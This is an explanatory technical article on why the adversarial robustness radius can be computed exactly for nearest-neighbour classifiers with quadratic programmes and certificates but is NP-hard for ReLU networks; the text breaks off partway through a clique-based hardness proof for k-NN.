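# Why adversarial robustness can be computed exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers but generally not for deep networks

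## The smallest change that alters a prediction, and what it takes to compute it

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its prediction when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. A classifier here is any fixed rule f that takes a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one of a finite set of labels. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that makes f return a different label. Some inputs lie so close to a boundary between labels that an imperceptible change is enough, while others can be changed considerably and keep their label. The natural measure of robustness at a given input is therefore how far one has to move from it before the label changes.

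How hard that distance is to compute depends on the classifier. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, or 1-NN, gives an input the label of the closest example in its training data. If closeness is measured by straight-line distance, a computer can find the answer exactly and in reasonable time. A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units output max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. For these networks the same problem is NP-hard (explained below), and researchers usually settle for a range that must contain the answer.

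### The robustness radius, and bounds on it

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call this distance the robustness radius and write it as a constrained minimum:

ρ(f, x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

The radius at x is the distance from x to the closest input x′ that the classifier labels differently. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that is wrong about x still has a radius at x. Experimenters therefore usually average the radius over inputs that the classifier gets right.

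A smallest change that alters the prediction may not exist. Suppose one training point, labelled A, is at 0 on a line, another, labelled B, is at 2, and ties go to A. Every point beyond 1 then gets the label B, but 1 itself gets A, so an input at 0 has no closest B point, because there is always another B point nearer to 1. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, therefore write the radius as an infimum, the largest number that no successful change falls below, which is 1 here. The distinction matters only for changes of exactly that size. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) shows that handling it takes little extra computation, by solving the problem with the boundary included and then checking whether the answer is strictly below the size in question.

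An attack gives an upper bound on the radius, the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction, by finding an input with a changed label. If it finds one at distance 0.3, the radius is at most 0.3. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size alters the prediction. If it covers every change up to 0.2, the radius is at least 0.2. Exact analysis computes the radius itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the best attack and the best certificate coincide at that value.

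Relying on an attack alone can greatly overestimate a classifier's robustness. Yang and colleagues trained a 1-NN rule to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with each image compressed to 25 numbers, and ran several attacks on 100 test images that the rule classified correctly. Three earlier attacks needed average changes of 0.161, 0.251 and 0.262. Even the smallest of these is more than twice the true average radius of 0.070.

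### Two distances that are easy to confuse

Three norms are in common use. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the coordinates, the l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length of the change, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. A radius can be interpreted only if its norm is known, because the same change can have very different sizes in different norms. For example, shifting every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 is a change of size 78.4 in l1, 2.8 in l2 and 0.1 in l-infinity.

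A nearest-neighbour rule uses a distance to decide which training points are nearest, and this need not be the norm that measures the attacker's change. Wang and colleagues, for example, use Euclidean distance inside the classifier but measure perturbations in l2, l1 or l-infinity. Unlike changing the perturbation norm, changing the classifier's distance alters the regions in which each label applies, which can make an easy problem hard. Barceló and colleagues prove that the 1-NN problem is NP-complete when l1 is used both to select the neighbour and to measure the change.

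### What "easy" and "hard" mean here

Complexity theorists compare problems by how the worst-case running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial time as the accepted standard of feasibility and exponential growth as the traditional mark of an intractable problem. An algorithm taking n^100 steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use. However, the online textbook OpenDSA notes that nearly all known polynomial-time problems have algorithms of degree four or less, and that exponential algorithms almost never have a base close to one.

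Complexity theory deals mainly with yes-or-no questions, so we can ask whether any input within distance ε of x has a different label. Anyone who can answer this for every ε can approximate the radius by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. A "yes" answer also has short evidence, the altered input, which can be checked by running the classifier on it. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP.

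Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, which would amount to proving the conjecture P ≠ NP. That conjecture is still open, although *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had long regarded as a warm-up for it. Because P ≠ NP is unproven, "NP-hard" means "no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP". The term also describes only the worst case, so the computation may still be quick for particular classifiers and inputs.

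### Cutting the input space into convex pieces

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because some segments cross its hole. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities and equations, so it has flat sides and is always convex. Minimising a linear function over a polyhedron is called a linear programme, and minimising a convex quadratic function, such as squared Euclidean distance, over one is called a convex quadratic programme. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for both.

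These problems are tractable because a local search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a short proof in *Convex Optimization*. Suppose a point is the best in its neighbourhood but a better one exists elsewhere in the set. The segment joining the two stays inside the set, and because the objective is convex, points on that segment arbitrarily close to the first point are already better than it, which contradicts the assumption. Without convexity, local search may stop at a poor answer with no indication of how poor it is, and methods that guarantee the global optimum take exponential time in the worst case.

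Yang and colleagues generalise this method. They call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if the whole input space can be divided into s convex polyhedra, each described by at most m linear constraints, so that the label is constant on each polyhedron. To find the radius at x, they discard the polyhedra with the same label as x and compute the point nearest to x in each of the others. The closest of these points is the closest input with a different label, because the polyhedra cover the whole space. Its distance from x is the radius, so the same calculation gives both the best attack and the best certificate.

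Finding the nearest point of one polyhedron is a quadratic programme if the perturbation norm is l2. For l-infinity a small trick makes it linear: introduce one extra variable t, require every coordinate to change by at most t in either direction, and minimise t. This gives d + 1 variables and m + 2d constraints. The l1 case works in a similar way, with one extra variable for each coordinate. Yang and colleagues prove that for all three norms the whole procedure takes time

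s × (a polynomial in m and d).

For example, suppose a classifier splits the plane into three polyhedra, each defined by at most two constraints. Everything to the left of the vertical line z₁ = −1.5 has the label B. The slanted line z₁ + z₂ = 2 divides the rest into a piece above it labelled B and a piece below it labelled A, which contains the origin. The left-hand piece is 1.5 away from the origin in all three norms. The piece above the slanted line is 2 away in l1, about 1.41 in l2 and 1 in l-infinity. The radius at the origin is the smaller of the two distances, which is 1.5 in l1, about 1.41 in l2 and 1 in l-infinity. The nearest input labelled B is in the left-hand piece under l1, but above the slanted line under the other two norms.

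Adding constraints or dimensions increases the time needed to solve each programme, but only polynomially. The total time also grows in proportion to s, the number of polyhedra, and nothing in the method keeps s small. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments, where a single polyhedron was quick to handle and the number of polyhedra dominated the running time.

The table gives that number for four kinds of classifier. The k-NN rule takes a majority vote among the k nearest training points. A decision tree runs an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. An ensemble adds up the outputs of several trees. In the nearest-neighbour rows, the classifier uses Euclidean distance to find neighbours.

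| Classifier | Number of pieces, s | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, n training points | n | 1,000 points: 1,000 |
| k-NN, n training points | n choose k | 1,000 points, k = 5: about 8 trillion |
| One decision tree, L leaves | L | 32 leaves: 32 |
| Ensemble of T trees, L leaves each | L to the power T | 10 trees of 32 leaves: about 10¹⁵ |

These are upper limits. For instance, many combinations of leaves contradict one another and describe an empty region, and Yang and colleagues found that most of the potential regions were empty for forests trained on real data. A huge s makes this method slow, but it does not prove that the problem is hard, because a cleverer method might avoid going through the list. Showing that no method can be fast in general requires a separate proof of NP-hardness.

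A large s is also a bigger obstacle to certificates than to attacks. Searching a few promising polyhedra and finding a point in one of them is enough for a valid attack, perhaps a good one. A certificate has to rule out every polyhedron with a different label, which requires either checking them all or an argument that rules out many at once.

### Why non-convexity is not the difference

Non-convexity alone does not explain why networks are harder to analyse than nearest-neighbour classifiers, because nearest-neighbour rules are non-convex too. It is often given as the reason, and Wang and colleagues write that for neural networks, "due to non-convexity", neither attack nor verification reaches the exact minimum perturbation. But if training points labelled B lie at −1 and 1 on a line, and one labelled A lies at 0, the 1-NN rule returns B to the left of −0.5 and to the right of 0.5, and A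 in between. The set of inputs labelled B is not convex, because the segment from −1 to 1 has both ends in B but passes through A. The radius at 0 is still trivial to compute, as it is the smaller of the distances to the two B intervals.

Like a nearest-neighbour classifier, a ReLU network divides the input space into convex pieces. Jordan and colleagues prove that the region where the network keeps a given label is a union of convex polytopes (bounded polyhedra) joined along their faces. The difficulty of computing robustness exactly depends on whether the inputs with a different label form a union of few convex pieces, and whether an algorithm can list those pieces.

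A short description of one region need not give a short description of what lies outside it. Jordan and colleagues construct an example from slabs, a slab being the space between two parallel flat surfaces. Each slab takes only two inequalities to describe, but many thin slabs cutting across a thicker one at different angles break its faces into separate fragments. With 101 slabs in 20 dimensions, their construction gives more than 10²⁰ fragments. If these slabs made up the region where a classifier keeps its label, an algorithm with the complete list of 101 slabs would still have no short list of places where the label changes. The useful list is instead a list of the pieces across the boundary, which have a different label.

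For a 1-NN rule with Euclidean distance, that list is easy to produce. The classifier stores n training points, each with one convex piece, so the list grows no faster than the classifier's own description. Under l1 there is still one region per training point, but the regions need not be convex, so the recipe fails at the inner step instead. A ReLU network can have far too many pieces to list, because each pattern of hidden units switched on and off can produce its own convex piece, and N units have 2^N conceivable patterns. A network with 40 hidden units, tiny by modern standards, has about a trillion such patterns, though its weights fit in a small file.

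## One nearest neighbour with Euclidean distance

Because a 1-NN rule has only one convex piece for each training point, its radius can be found by searching the pieces one at a time. Wang and colleagues made this search fast enough for standard image datasets, and their method also gives attacks and certificates if stopped early. Other researchers had the basic idea at about the same time. Yang and colleagues derived it from their general treatment of classifiers with convex pieces, and they note that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) introduced the same optimal attack on 1-NN in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, a paper on training neural networks.

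As before, x is the input and x′ the altered input. A same-class point is a training point with the label that the rule gives to x, and an other-class point is any other training point.

### The boundary between two training points is flat

Take a same-class point x_i and an other-class point x_j. The altered input is at least as close to x_j as to x_i when

‖x′ − x_j‖² ≤ ‖x′ − x_i‖²

Squaring the distances does no harm, because the smaller of two distances also has the smaller square. Multiplying out each side produces the term ‖x′‖² on both, and the two copies cancel. What remains is

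2(x_j − x_i) · x′ ≥ ‖x_j‖² − ‖x_i‖²

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The training points are fixed, so everything here is a known number except x′, which appears only to the first power. "Closer to x_j than to x_i" is therefore a linear inequality. The points where the two sides are equal form the bisector of x_i and x_j, the set of points equally far from both. In the plane it is a straight line that crosses the segment between the two training points at its midpoint, at a right angle. In higher dimensions it is a hyperplane, the flat equivalent.

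The cancellation is special to Euclidean distance. Under l1, for example, the bisector usually has bends in it.

### One quadratic programme for each other-class point

To change the label, an attacker has to bring x′ at least as close to some other-class point as to every same-class point. For a particular other-class point x_j, the smallest change that achieves this is the solution of the following problem:

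minimise ‖x′ − x‖² subject to 2(x_j − x_i) · x′ ≥ ‖x_j‖² − ‖x_i‖² for every same-class point x_i

This is a convex quadratic programme because the objective is convex and quadratic and the constraints are linear. The radius is the smallest distance found by solving one programme for each point from another class. There are fewer than n programmes, each with fewer than n constraints, so the calculation takes polynomial time, as Barceló and colleagues also prove.

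The constraints allow ties between x_j and a same-class point, but these don't affect the radius because an arbitrarily small step towards x_j breaks the tie, provided that no same-class point coincides with x_j.

The programme has no constraints that compare x_j with the rest of the other-class points. If x′ is closer to x_j than to every same-class point, the training point nearest to x′ may not be x_j, but it cannot be a same-class point, so the label still changes. Conversely, if the label at x′ has changed, the training point nearest to x′ is an other-class point, and x′ satisfies all the constraints in that point's programme. Each programme's region may be larger than the piece around its x_j, but together the regions cover exactly the inputs whose label differs from that of x. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, omitting the comparisons between other-class points removes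 about nine tenths of the constraints.

Geometers call the piece around a training point its Voronoi cell, and all the cells together the Voronoi diagram. An obvious way to compute the radius would be to construct the diagram first and then measure the distance from x to each cell. Wang and colleagues point out that this works only in low dimensions, because constructing the diagram takes time of order

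n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉

where ⌈d/2⌉ is half the dimension, rounded up. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, the second term is 60,000 to the power 392, a number with more than 1,800 digits.

The quadratic programmes avoid this computation because they use only the inequalities that define a cell, without listing its corners and edges. A polyhedron defined by few inequalities can have an enormous number of corners. For example, a cube in 784 dimensions needs only 1,568 inequalities, two for each coordinate, but has about 10²³⁶ corners. Constructing a Voronoi diagram means working out how all the flat sides of the cells meet, whereas a quadratic programme finds only the point in a cell closest to the input.

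### A worked example, and why straight lines are not enough

Let the input be the origin, (0, 0). The training set has two same-class points, P = (0, 1) and Q = (1, −1.5), and one other-class point, R = (2, 0). The input is at distance 1 from P, about 1.80 from Q and 2 from R, so P determines its label. Writing the altered input as (z₁, z₂), the formula above gives two constraints:

closer to R than to P: 4z₁ − 2z₂ ≥ 3

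closer to R than to Q: 2z₁ + 3z₂ ≥ 0.75

The nearest point to the origin that satisfies both constraints is (0.656, −0.188), so the radius is its distance, 0.683. Both constraints hold with equality there, so the point lies where the two bisectors cross, equally far from P, Q and R.

An attacker who considered only P would find a slightly closer point, but it would not change the label. The point on the bisector of P and R closest to the origin is (0.6, −0.3), at distance 0.671. It is 1.26 from Q and 1.43 from R, so its nearest neighbour is Q. In general, checking the nearest point on each bisector separately is not enough, because the best altered input can lie where many bisectors meet, and the number of possible intersections grows exponentially.

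If the input moves straight towards R, z₂ stays at 0 and the label changes when z₁ reaches 0.75. This attack is valid but about 10% longer than necessary. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed an attack of this kind. It moves the input in a straight line towards each other-class point in turn, stops each time the label changes, and keeps the shortest move. They stated that this is optimal for 1-NN, but Wang and colleagues showed that its answer can be worse than the optimum by any factor.

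The attacker has to cross a bisector, and the shortest path to a flat surface is perpendicular to it. For the bisector of P and R, that path is parallel to the line from P to R, whereas the straight-line attack follows the line from the input to R. The mistake is easy to make because getting closer to R seems to require heading for R, but moving away from P helps just as much.

The shortest path to the decision boundary can be almost perpendicular to the direction of the nearest other-class point. Suppose the only same-class point is (10, −1) and the only other-class point is (10, 2). Their bisector is the horizontal line z₂ = 0.5, so an input at the origin needs to move up by only 0.5 to reach it. The straight line from the origin towards (10, 2) meets the bisector at (2.5, 0.5), after a distance of 2.55, about five times as far. If both training points move out to z₁ = 100, the radius is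 still 0.5, but the straight-line attack needs a change of about 25.

### Certificates from distances alone

The simplest certificate uses only two distances. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest same-class point and D the distance to the nearest other-class point. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, prove that no change smaller than

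(D − d) / 2

can alter the label. By the triangle inequality, moving x by a distance r changes its distance from any training point by at most r. After the move, the same-class point is at most d + r away and every other-class point is at least D − r away. The same-class point stays ahead as long as d + r is less than D − r, that is, as long as r is less than half of D − d. In the worked example, d is 1 and D is 2, so the certificate is 0.5.

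This argument assumes the worst possible geometry, in which a single move takes the input directly away from the same-class point and directly towards the other-class point. That can happen only if the input lies on the segment between them. A better certificate uses the distance to the bisector, which takes the actual positions into account. If d_i and d_j are the distances from x to a same-class point x_i and an other-class point x_j, and d_j is the larger, the distance from x to their bisector is

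(d_j² − d_i²) / (2‖x_j − x_i‖)

An attacker who wants x_j to be the nearest neighbour has to cross the bisectors between x_j and all the same-class points, and so has to move at least as far as the most distant of those not yet crossed. The attacker is free to choose x_j, however, so the certificate for the input is the smallest of these values over all other-class points:

certificate = min over other-class x_j of [ max over same-class x_i of (d_j² − d_i²) / (2‖x_j − x_i‖) ]

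with any negative value replaced by zero. Wang and colleagues derive this formula, which requires no optimisation. In the worked example there is only one other-class point, and the more distant of its two bisectors is the one with P, so the certificate is 0.671.

The bisector certificate is never worse than the one from the triangle inequality, as factorising the numerator shows. The distance to the bisector equals

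(d_j − d_i)/2 × (d_j + d_i)/‖x_j − x_i‖

The triangle inequality makes ‖x_j − x_i‖ at most d_j + d_i, so the right-hand factor is at least 1. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) proves a more general version of this comparison. It also shows that the improvement remains when only the nearest same-class point is used, so the bisector certificate takes about as much computation as the simpler one.

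The four answers for the worked example are as follows.

| Method | Type of result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | Certificate | 0.5 |
| Most distant single bisector | Certificate | 0.671 |
| Quadratic programme | Radius | 0.683 |
| Straight line towards R | Attack | 0.75 |

The difference between the two certificates can be large in practice. Voráček and Hein studied nearest-prototype classifiers, which follow the 1-NN rule but replace the training set with a smaller set of learned points. For one with 4,000 prototypes, trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, the triangle-inequality certificate averaged 0.39 and the bisector certificate 1.86, while the average radius was 1.99. They also re-examined an earlier prototype classifier, for which the weaker certificate had shown that 34.4% of test images were both correctly classified and safe from any change up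 to 1.58. Exact computation on the same classifier gave 67.1%, so the weaker certificate had missed about half of these images.

The bisector certificate is sometimes exact, and a quick check can show this. The check takes the pair of training points that determines the certificate and finds the point on their bisector nearest to x. If no other same-class point is closer to this bisector point than x_j is, the bisector point is a successful attack. Its distance from x equals the certificate, so that distance is the radius. This check gave the exact radius for about a third of the correctly classified MNIST images for Voráček and Hein's classifier, without solving any quadratic programmes. It fails in the worked example because Q is closer to the bisector point than x_j is.

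### How an attack and a certificate meet

The bisector certificate takes account of one constraint at a time. A stronger certificate combines several. In the worked example, any point that satisfies both constraints also satisfies every sum of them with non-negative weights. Adding 25 times the constraint for P to 6 times the constraint for Q gives

112z₁ − 32z₂ ≥ 79.5

The distance from the origin to this half-plane is 79.5 divided by √(112² + 32²), which is 0.683. Every altered input that is closer to R than to P and Q lies in the half-plane, so no successful attack can be smaller than 0.683. The point (0.656, −0.188) is an attack of that size, so the radius is 0.683. A reader can check both the bound and the attack with a calculator, without knowing how they were found.

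The weights 25 and 6 are the best, but other weights also give valid certificates. Equal weights give 0.616, and a weight of zero on the constraint for Q gives the single-bisector value of 0.671. Finding the best weights is itself an optimisation problem, called the dual of the original quadratic programme, which is called the primal.

To write the dual down, let δ = x′ − x be the change to the input. For a fixed other-class point x_j, define a_i = x_j − x_i and c_i = (d_j² − d_i²)/2, so that the constraint for each same-class point becomes a_i · δ ≥ c_i. Give each constraint a weight λ_i ≥ 0, and let v be the weighted sum of the vectors a_i. The dual problem is to choose the weights that maximise

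Σ λ_i c_i − ½‖v‖²

This quantity is never larger than ½‖δ‖² for any δ that satisfies the constraints. Adding the weighted constraints gives Σ λ_i c_i ≤ v · δ. Because ½‖v − δ‖² cannot be negative, v · δ is at most ½‖v‖² + ½‖δ‖². Combining the two inequalities and subtracting ½‖v‖² from both sides gives this bound, known as weak duality. If some choice of weights gives the dual a positive value q, making x_j the nearest neighbour requires a change of size at least √(2q).

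Strong duality means that the best dual value equals the best primal value. Wang and colleagues show that it holds here whenever x_j does not coincide with a same-class point. The optimal change is then δ = v, a weighted sum of the vectors from same-class points to x_j. Only points whose constraints hold with equality at the optimum can have positive weights.

Any δ that satisfies the constraints for a single other-class point is an attack. A certificate for the input needs a set of weights for every other-class point, and it equals the smallest of the resulting bounds. Any non-negative weights will do, so rough weights that are quicker to find still give a valid, if smaller, certificate. The single-bisector formula is the special case in which only one weight in each programme is positive.

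### Making the calculation fast

The method runs in polynomial time, but solving all the programmes in a straightforward way is too slow to be practical. Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes more than n³ steps, and they report that a commercial solver needed 20 seconds for one programme with n = 6,000. An MNIST test image has about 54,000 other-class points, so at that speed a single image would take more than 12 days. They reduced the time per image to seconds by solving each programme faster and skipping most of them.

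The faster solver, greedy coordinate ascent, works on the dual and exploits the small number of positive weights. In a sample of 100 MNIST programmes, each with thousands of weights, an average of about 50 were positive at the optimum. The solver starts with every weight at zero. At each step it finds the weight whose adjustment looks most promising and sets it to its best value with the others held fixed.

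In the worked example, the solver begins with P, whose constraint the unmoved input violates most. It sets the weight for P to 0.3, which moves the candidate to (0.6, −0.3) and gives a certificate of 0.671, the same as the single-bisector bound. The candidate still violates the constraint for Q, so the solver sets the weight for Q to 0.069. This moves the candidate to (0.669, −0.196) and raises the certificate to 0.682. The candidate now satisfies both constraints, so it is an attack of size 0.697. After these two steps, the radius must lie between 0.682 and 0.697, and further steps narrow the range. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a tenth of the MNIST training set, this solver was more than 60 times faster than three standard ones.

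Before solving a programme, the method also discards same-class points that cannot affect the result. Suppose the example had another same-class point at (−10, 0). Its bisector with R is the vertical line z₁ = −4, and the input is on R's side, 4 away from the line. The attacker never needs to move more than 2, because that is enough to reach R itself. A move that short cannot cross the bisector, so the solver can leave out this point's constraint. In general, the method drops a same-class point if the input is on x_j's side of their bisector and further from it than the attacker could need to move.

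Most of the reduction in computation comes from skipping whole programmes. The method skips any programme for which a single-bisector certificate is larger than the smallest attack found so far. The answer remains exact because a skipped programme has been proved unable to produce a smaller change. Suppose the example had another point of the other class at (0, 4). Its bisector with P is the line z₂ = 2.5, so making (0, 4) the nearest neighbour takes a change of at least 2.5. An attack of size 0.75 towards R already exists, so the method can skip the programme for (0, 4). Voráček and Hein extend this idea by also stopping a programme partway through, as soon as its dual value exceeds the size of the smallest attack found.

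Skipping works best when the method finds a small attack early, so it sorts the points from other classes by their distance from the input and starts with the nearest. On MNIST, sorting and skipping together cut the number of programmes from about 54,000 per image to an average of 2.53. Without sorting, the average was 25.49. To decide what to skip, Wang and colleagues compared each point from another class with only eight points from the input's class, and found this was enough. Without parallel processing across images, the average time per image was 8.3 seconds with sorting and 36.7 seconds without.

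### Measuring the change in l1 or l-infinity

If the attacker's change is measured in the l1 or l-infinity norm but the classifier still uses Euclidean distance, the constraints stay the same. Only the objective changes, and the extra variables described earlier turn each quadratic programme into a linear one. Duality and skipping work as before.

In the worked example, the l-infinity radius is 0.656, and the nearest altered input is again the point where the two bisectors cross. The l1 radius is 0.75, and the nearest altered input is (0.75, 0). The straight-line attack ends at the same point, so it is optimal for l1 in this example.

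The single-bisector certificate also extends to l1 and l-infinity changes, with the same numerator. In the denominator, the largest absolute coordinate of x_j − x_i replaces the length ‖x_j − x_i‖ for l1 changes, and the sum of the absolute coordinates replaces it for l-infinity changes. For P and R the difference is (2, −1), which gives certificates of 3/4 = 0.75 in l1 and 3/6 = 0.5 in l-infinity. The l1 certificate is exact in this example, while the l-infinity certificate is well below the l-infinity radius.

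The linear programmes are also practical to solve. For Voráček and Hein's MNIST classifier with 4,000 prototypes, exact analysis took an average of 0.54 seconds per image in l1, 0.49 in l2 and 1.3 in l-infinity.

### What the exact method found on images

Wang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. For each dataset, they took 100 test images that the 1-NN rule classified correctly and compared the exact radius with their own certificate and several attacks. The table gives the average l2 size of the change and the total time for all 100 images.

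| Method | Type | MNIST: size | MNIST: time | Fashion-MNIST: size | Fashion-MNIST: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-bisector formula | Certificate | 1.370 | 102 s | 1.073 | 101 s |
| All programmes, with skipping | Exact | 1.491 | 178 s | 1.128 | 131 s |
| Ten nearest programmes | Attack | 1.491 | 108 s | 1.128 | 66 s |
| Nearest programme only | Attack | 1.530 | 44 s | 1.142 | 38 s |
| Smoothed substitute | Attack | 1.616 | 164 s | 1.264 | 146 s |
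| Straight line, best of ten | Attack | 1.755 | 512 s | 1.413 | 504 s |
| Straight line, one target | Attack | 1.851 | 145 s | 1.446 | 116 s |
| Towards a class average | Attack | 4.561 | 41 s | 4.179 | 39 s |

The average MNIST radius of 1.491 equals changing each of the 784 pixels by about 5% of the range from black to white. The straight-line attack with one target overestimated the average radius by 24% on MNIST and 28% on Fashion-MNIST. Trying ten targets reduced these errors only to 18% and 25%, so choosing a poor target was not the main problem. Solving the single nearest quadratic programme took less than a third as long as one straight-line attack on MNIST and came within 3% of the radius. The smoothed-substitute attack, which attacks a differentiable approximation of the 1-NN rule, had smaller errors than the straight-line attack, at 8% on MNIST and 12% on Fashion-MNIST.

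The ten-programme attack matched the exact average to three decimal places on both datasets, but running the attack alone would not have shown that its answer was right. On MNIST, the exact method took about 70 seconds longer and proved that no smaller change existed for any of the 100 images. The single-bisector certificate, which involves no programmes, reached 92% of the radius on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST.

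These are averages over small samples from two datasets, but Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern more widely. They measured changes in l-infinity on nine two-class datasets, several of which did not contain images. An attack that moved straight towards the nearest other-class point needed average changes between 1.2 and 2.9 times the true radius. Searching only the pieces around nearby other-class points matched the exact average to three decimal places on five of the datasets and came within about 5% on the rest. The hard part of attacking 1-NN well is therefore choosing the right direction, and if an optimiser chooses it, searching the few nearest pieces is usually enough.

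An average also doesn't show how much the radius varies between images. Voráček and Hein computed exact results for a 1-NN rule that classified 96.9% of MNIST test images correctly. They found that 52.1% of the test images were both correctly classified and safe against any change of up to 1.5 in l2. At 2.0, the figure fell to 23.7%. A later section compares these figures with those for neural networks, since the comparison depends on what can be computed for the networks.

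Voráček and Hein's calculations also exclude altered inputs with pixels darker than black or brighter than white, which Wang and colleagues and the programmes above allow. Excluding them takes two more linear inequalities per pixel, so each programme remains convex and solvable in polynomial time. The radius can only stay the same or grow, because the attacker has fewer options. In the worked example, forbidding negative values of z₂ for the altered input would rule out (0.656, −0.188) and raise the l2 radius from 0.683 to 0.75. For the classifier with 4,000 prototypes, adding the pixel limits raised the average single-bisector certificate from 1.86 to 1.96, close to the exact average of 1.99. Wang and colleagues' radii are exact for an attacker who can choose any real numbers as pixel values, and are lower bounds for one who has to produce a valid image.

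## Three or more neighbours

With three or more neighbours, k-NN takes a majority vote, so one unusual training point cannot decide a prediction alone. An attacker has to change the result of the vote, and many different sets of training points could form the new majority. Each set is easy to check, but there are so many that exact analysis takes a lot of computation.

### One piece for every set of k neighbours

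The inputs whose k nearest neighbours are a given set of k training points form an order-k Voronoi cell. An ordinary Voronoi cell is the case k = 1. An input belongs to the cell if each of the k chosen points is at least as close to it as each of the other n − k training points. Yang and colleagues describe the cell with these k(n − k) comparisons. Under Euclidean distance each comparison is a linear inequality, as it was for 1-NN, so the cell is a convex polyhedron. The label is constant within the cell because the same k points vote on every input in it.

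With 1,000 training points, the numbers are as follows.

| k | Possible cells | Inequalities per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 2,991 |
| 5 | about 8.25 trillion | 4,975 |
| 7 | about 194 quadrillion | 6,951 |

Many of these cells may be empty, depending on the dimension. On a line, the k nearest points are always next to each other, so 1,000 points with k = 5 give only 996 non-empty cells. In high dimensions this restriction can disappear. The space of 784-pixel images can hold 785 training points that do not all lie on one flat surface. Any five of them are then the nearest neighbours of some input, which gives about 2.5 trillion non-empty cells.

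For two labels, Barceló and colleagues use a shorter description that avoids treating every cell separately. The vote goes to the other class when (k + 1)/2 other-class points are closer than all but at most (k − 1)/2 of the same-class points. For k = 3, each choice of two other-class points and one same-class point to ignore gives one quadratic programme like those for 1-NN, and the radius is again the smallest distance found. With 500 training points in each class, there are about 62 million programmes for k = 3 and 2.6 trillion for k = 5. At a thousandth of a second each, they would take 17 hours and 82 years respectively for a single input.

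The earlier worked example needs only one more point to show how the vote changes the geometry. The input was the origin, with same-class points P = (0, 1) and Q = (1, −1.5) and an other-class point R = (2, 0). Add another other-class point, S = (3, 1), and let k = 3. At the origin the voters are P, Q and R, so P and Q win by two votes to one. To change the result, the attacker has to bring both R and S into the vote, which means making them closer than P or closer than Q. There are two programmes:

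ignore Q, and make R and S closer than P: smallest change 1.5

ignore P, and make R and S closer than Q: smallest change 1.054

The radius is therefore 1.054, and the nearest altered input is (0.659, 0.823). This point is closer to P than the origin is, and P is still its nearest neighbour. The attack leaves P's vote in place and moves the input away from Q, whereas the best attack on the 1-NN rule moved it towards Q.

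### Polynomial for every fixed k

For any fixed odd k, the number of programmes is at most a fixed power of n, so Barceló and colleagues obtain a polynomial-time algorithm. Its running time is n^O(k), so the exponent grows in proportion to k.

A better kind of algorithm would take at most f(k) × n^c steps, where f can be any computable function but the exponent c doesn't depend on k. Complexity theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. Even with k as small as 9 and n = 1,000, an algorithm taking 2^k × n² steps would need 512 million, while one taking n^k steps would need 10²⁷.

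Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter, so such an algorithm is unlikely to exist. W[1] is a class of problems, similar in role to NP, that theorists use to study how running time depends on a parameter. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and theorists widely believe that no such problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The same proof shows that the yes-or-no version of the problem is NP-complete if k is part of the input and can grow with the dataset.

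### Hiding a clique in a training set

The proof translates a hard question about graphs into a question about k-NN. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are connected by edges, and a clique is a group of vertices that are all connected to one another. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of size q is NP-complete, and W[1]-complete with q as the parameter. Both results hold even for regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number of edges.

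Barceló and colleagues turn each vertex into a training point labelled B. They put q training points labelled A at the origin, which is also the input, and set k = 2q − 1, so label B needs q votes. Ties in distance go to B. Because the A points are all in the same place, an altered input gets the label B only if at least q of the B points are no farther from it than the origin is.

The positions of the B points encode the graph. For a graph with n vertices, the construction uses n blocks of n coordinates, with one block for each vertex. The point for vertex u has a 1 in position u of every block except its own. In its own block, it has a 1 in the position of each vertex connected to u. All its other coordinates in these blocks are 0. If u and v are connected, their points share a 1 in u's block and another in v's block, which puts them slightly closer together than the points for two unconnected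 vertices. A few extra coordinates, equal to 1 for every vertex, then set the distance to the origin. If each vertex has d edges, the distances are

α = √(2(n + d − 3)) from each B point to the origin, and between connected vertices

β = √(2(n + d − 1)) between unconnected vertices

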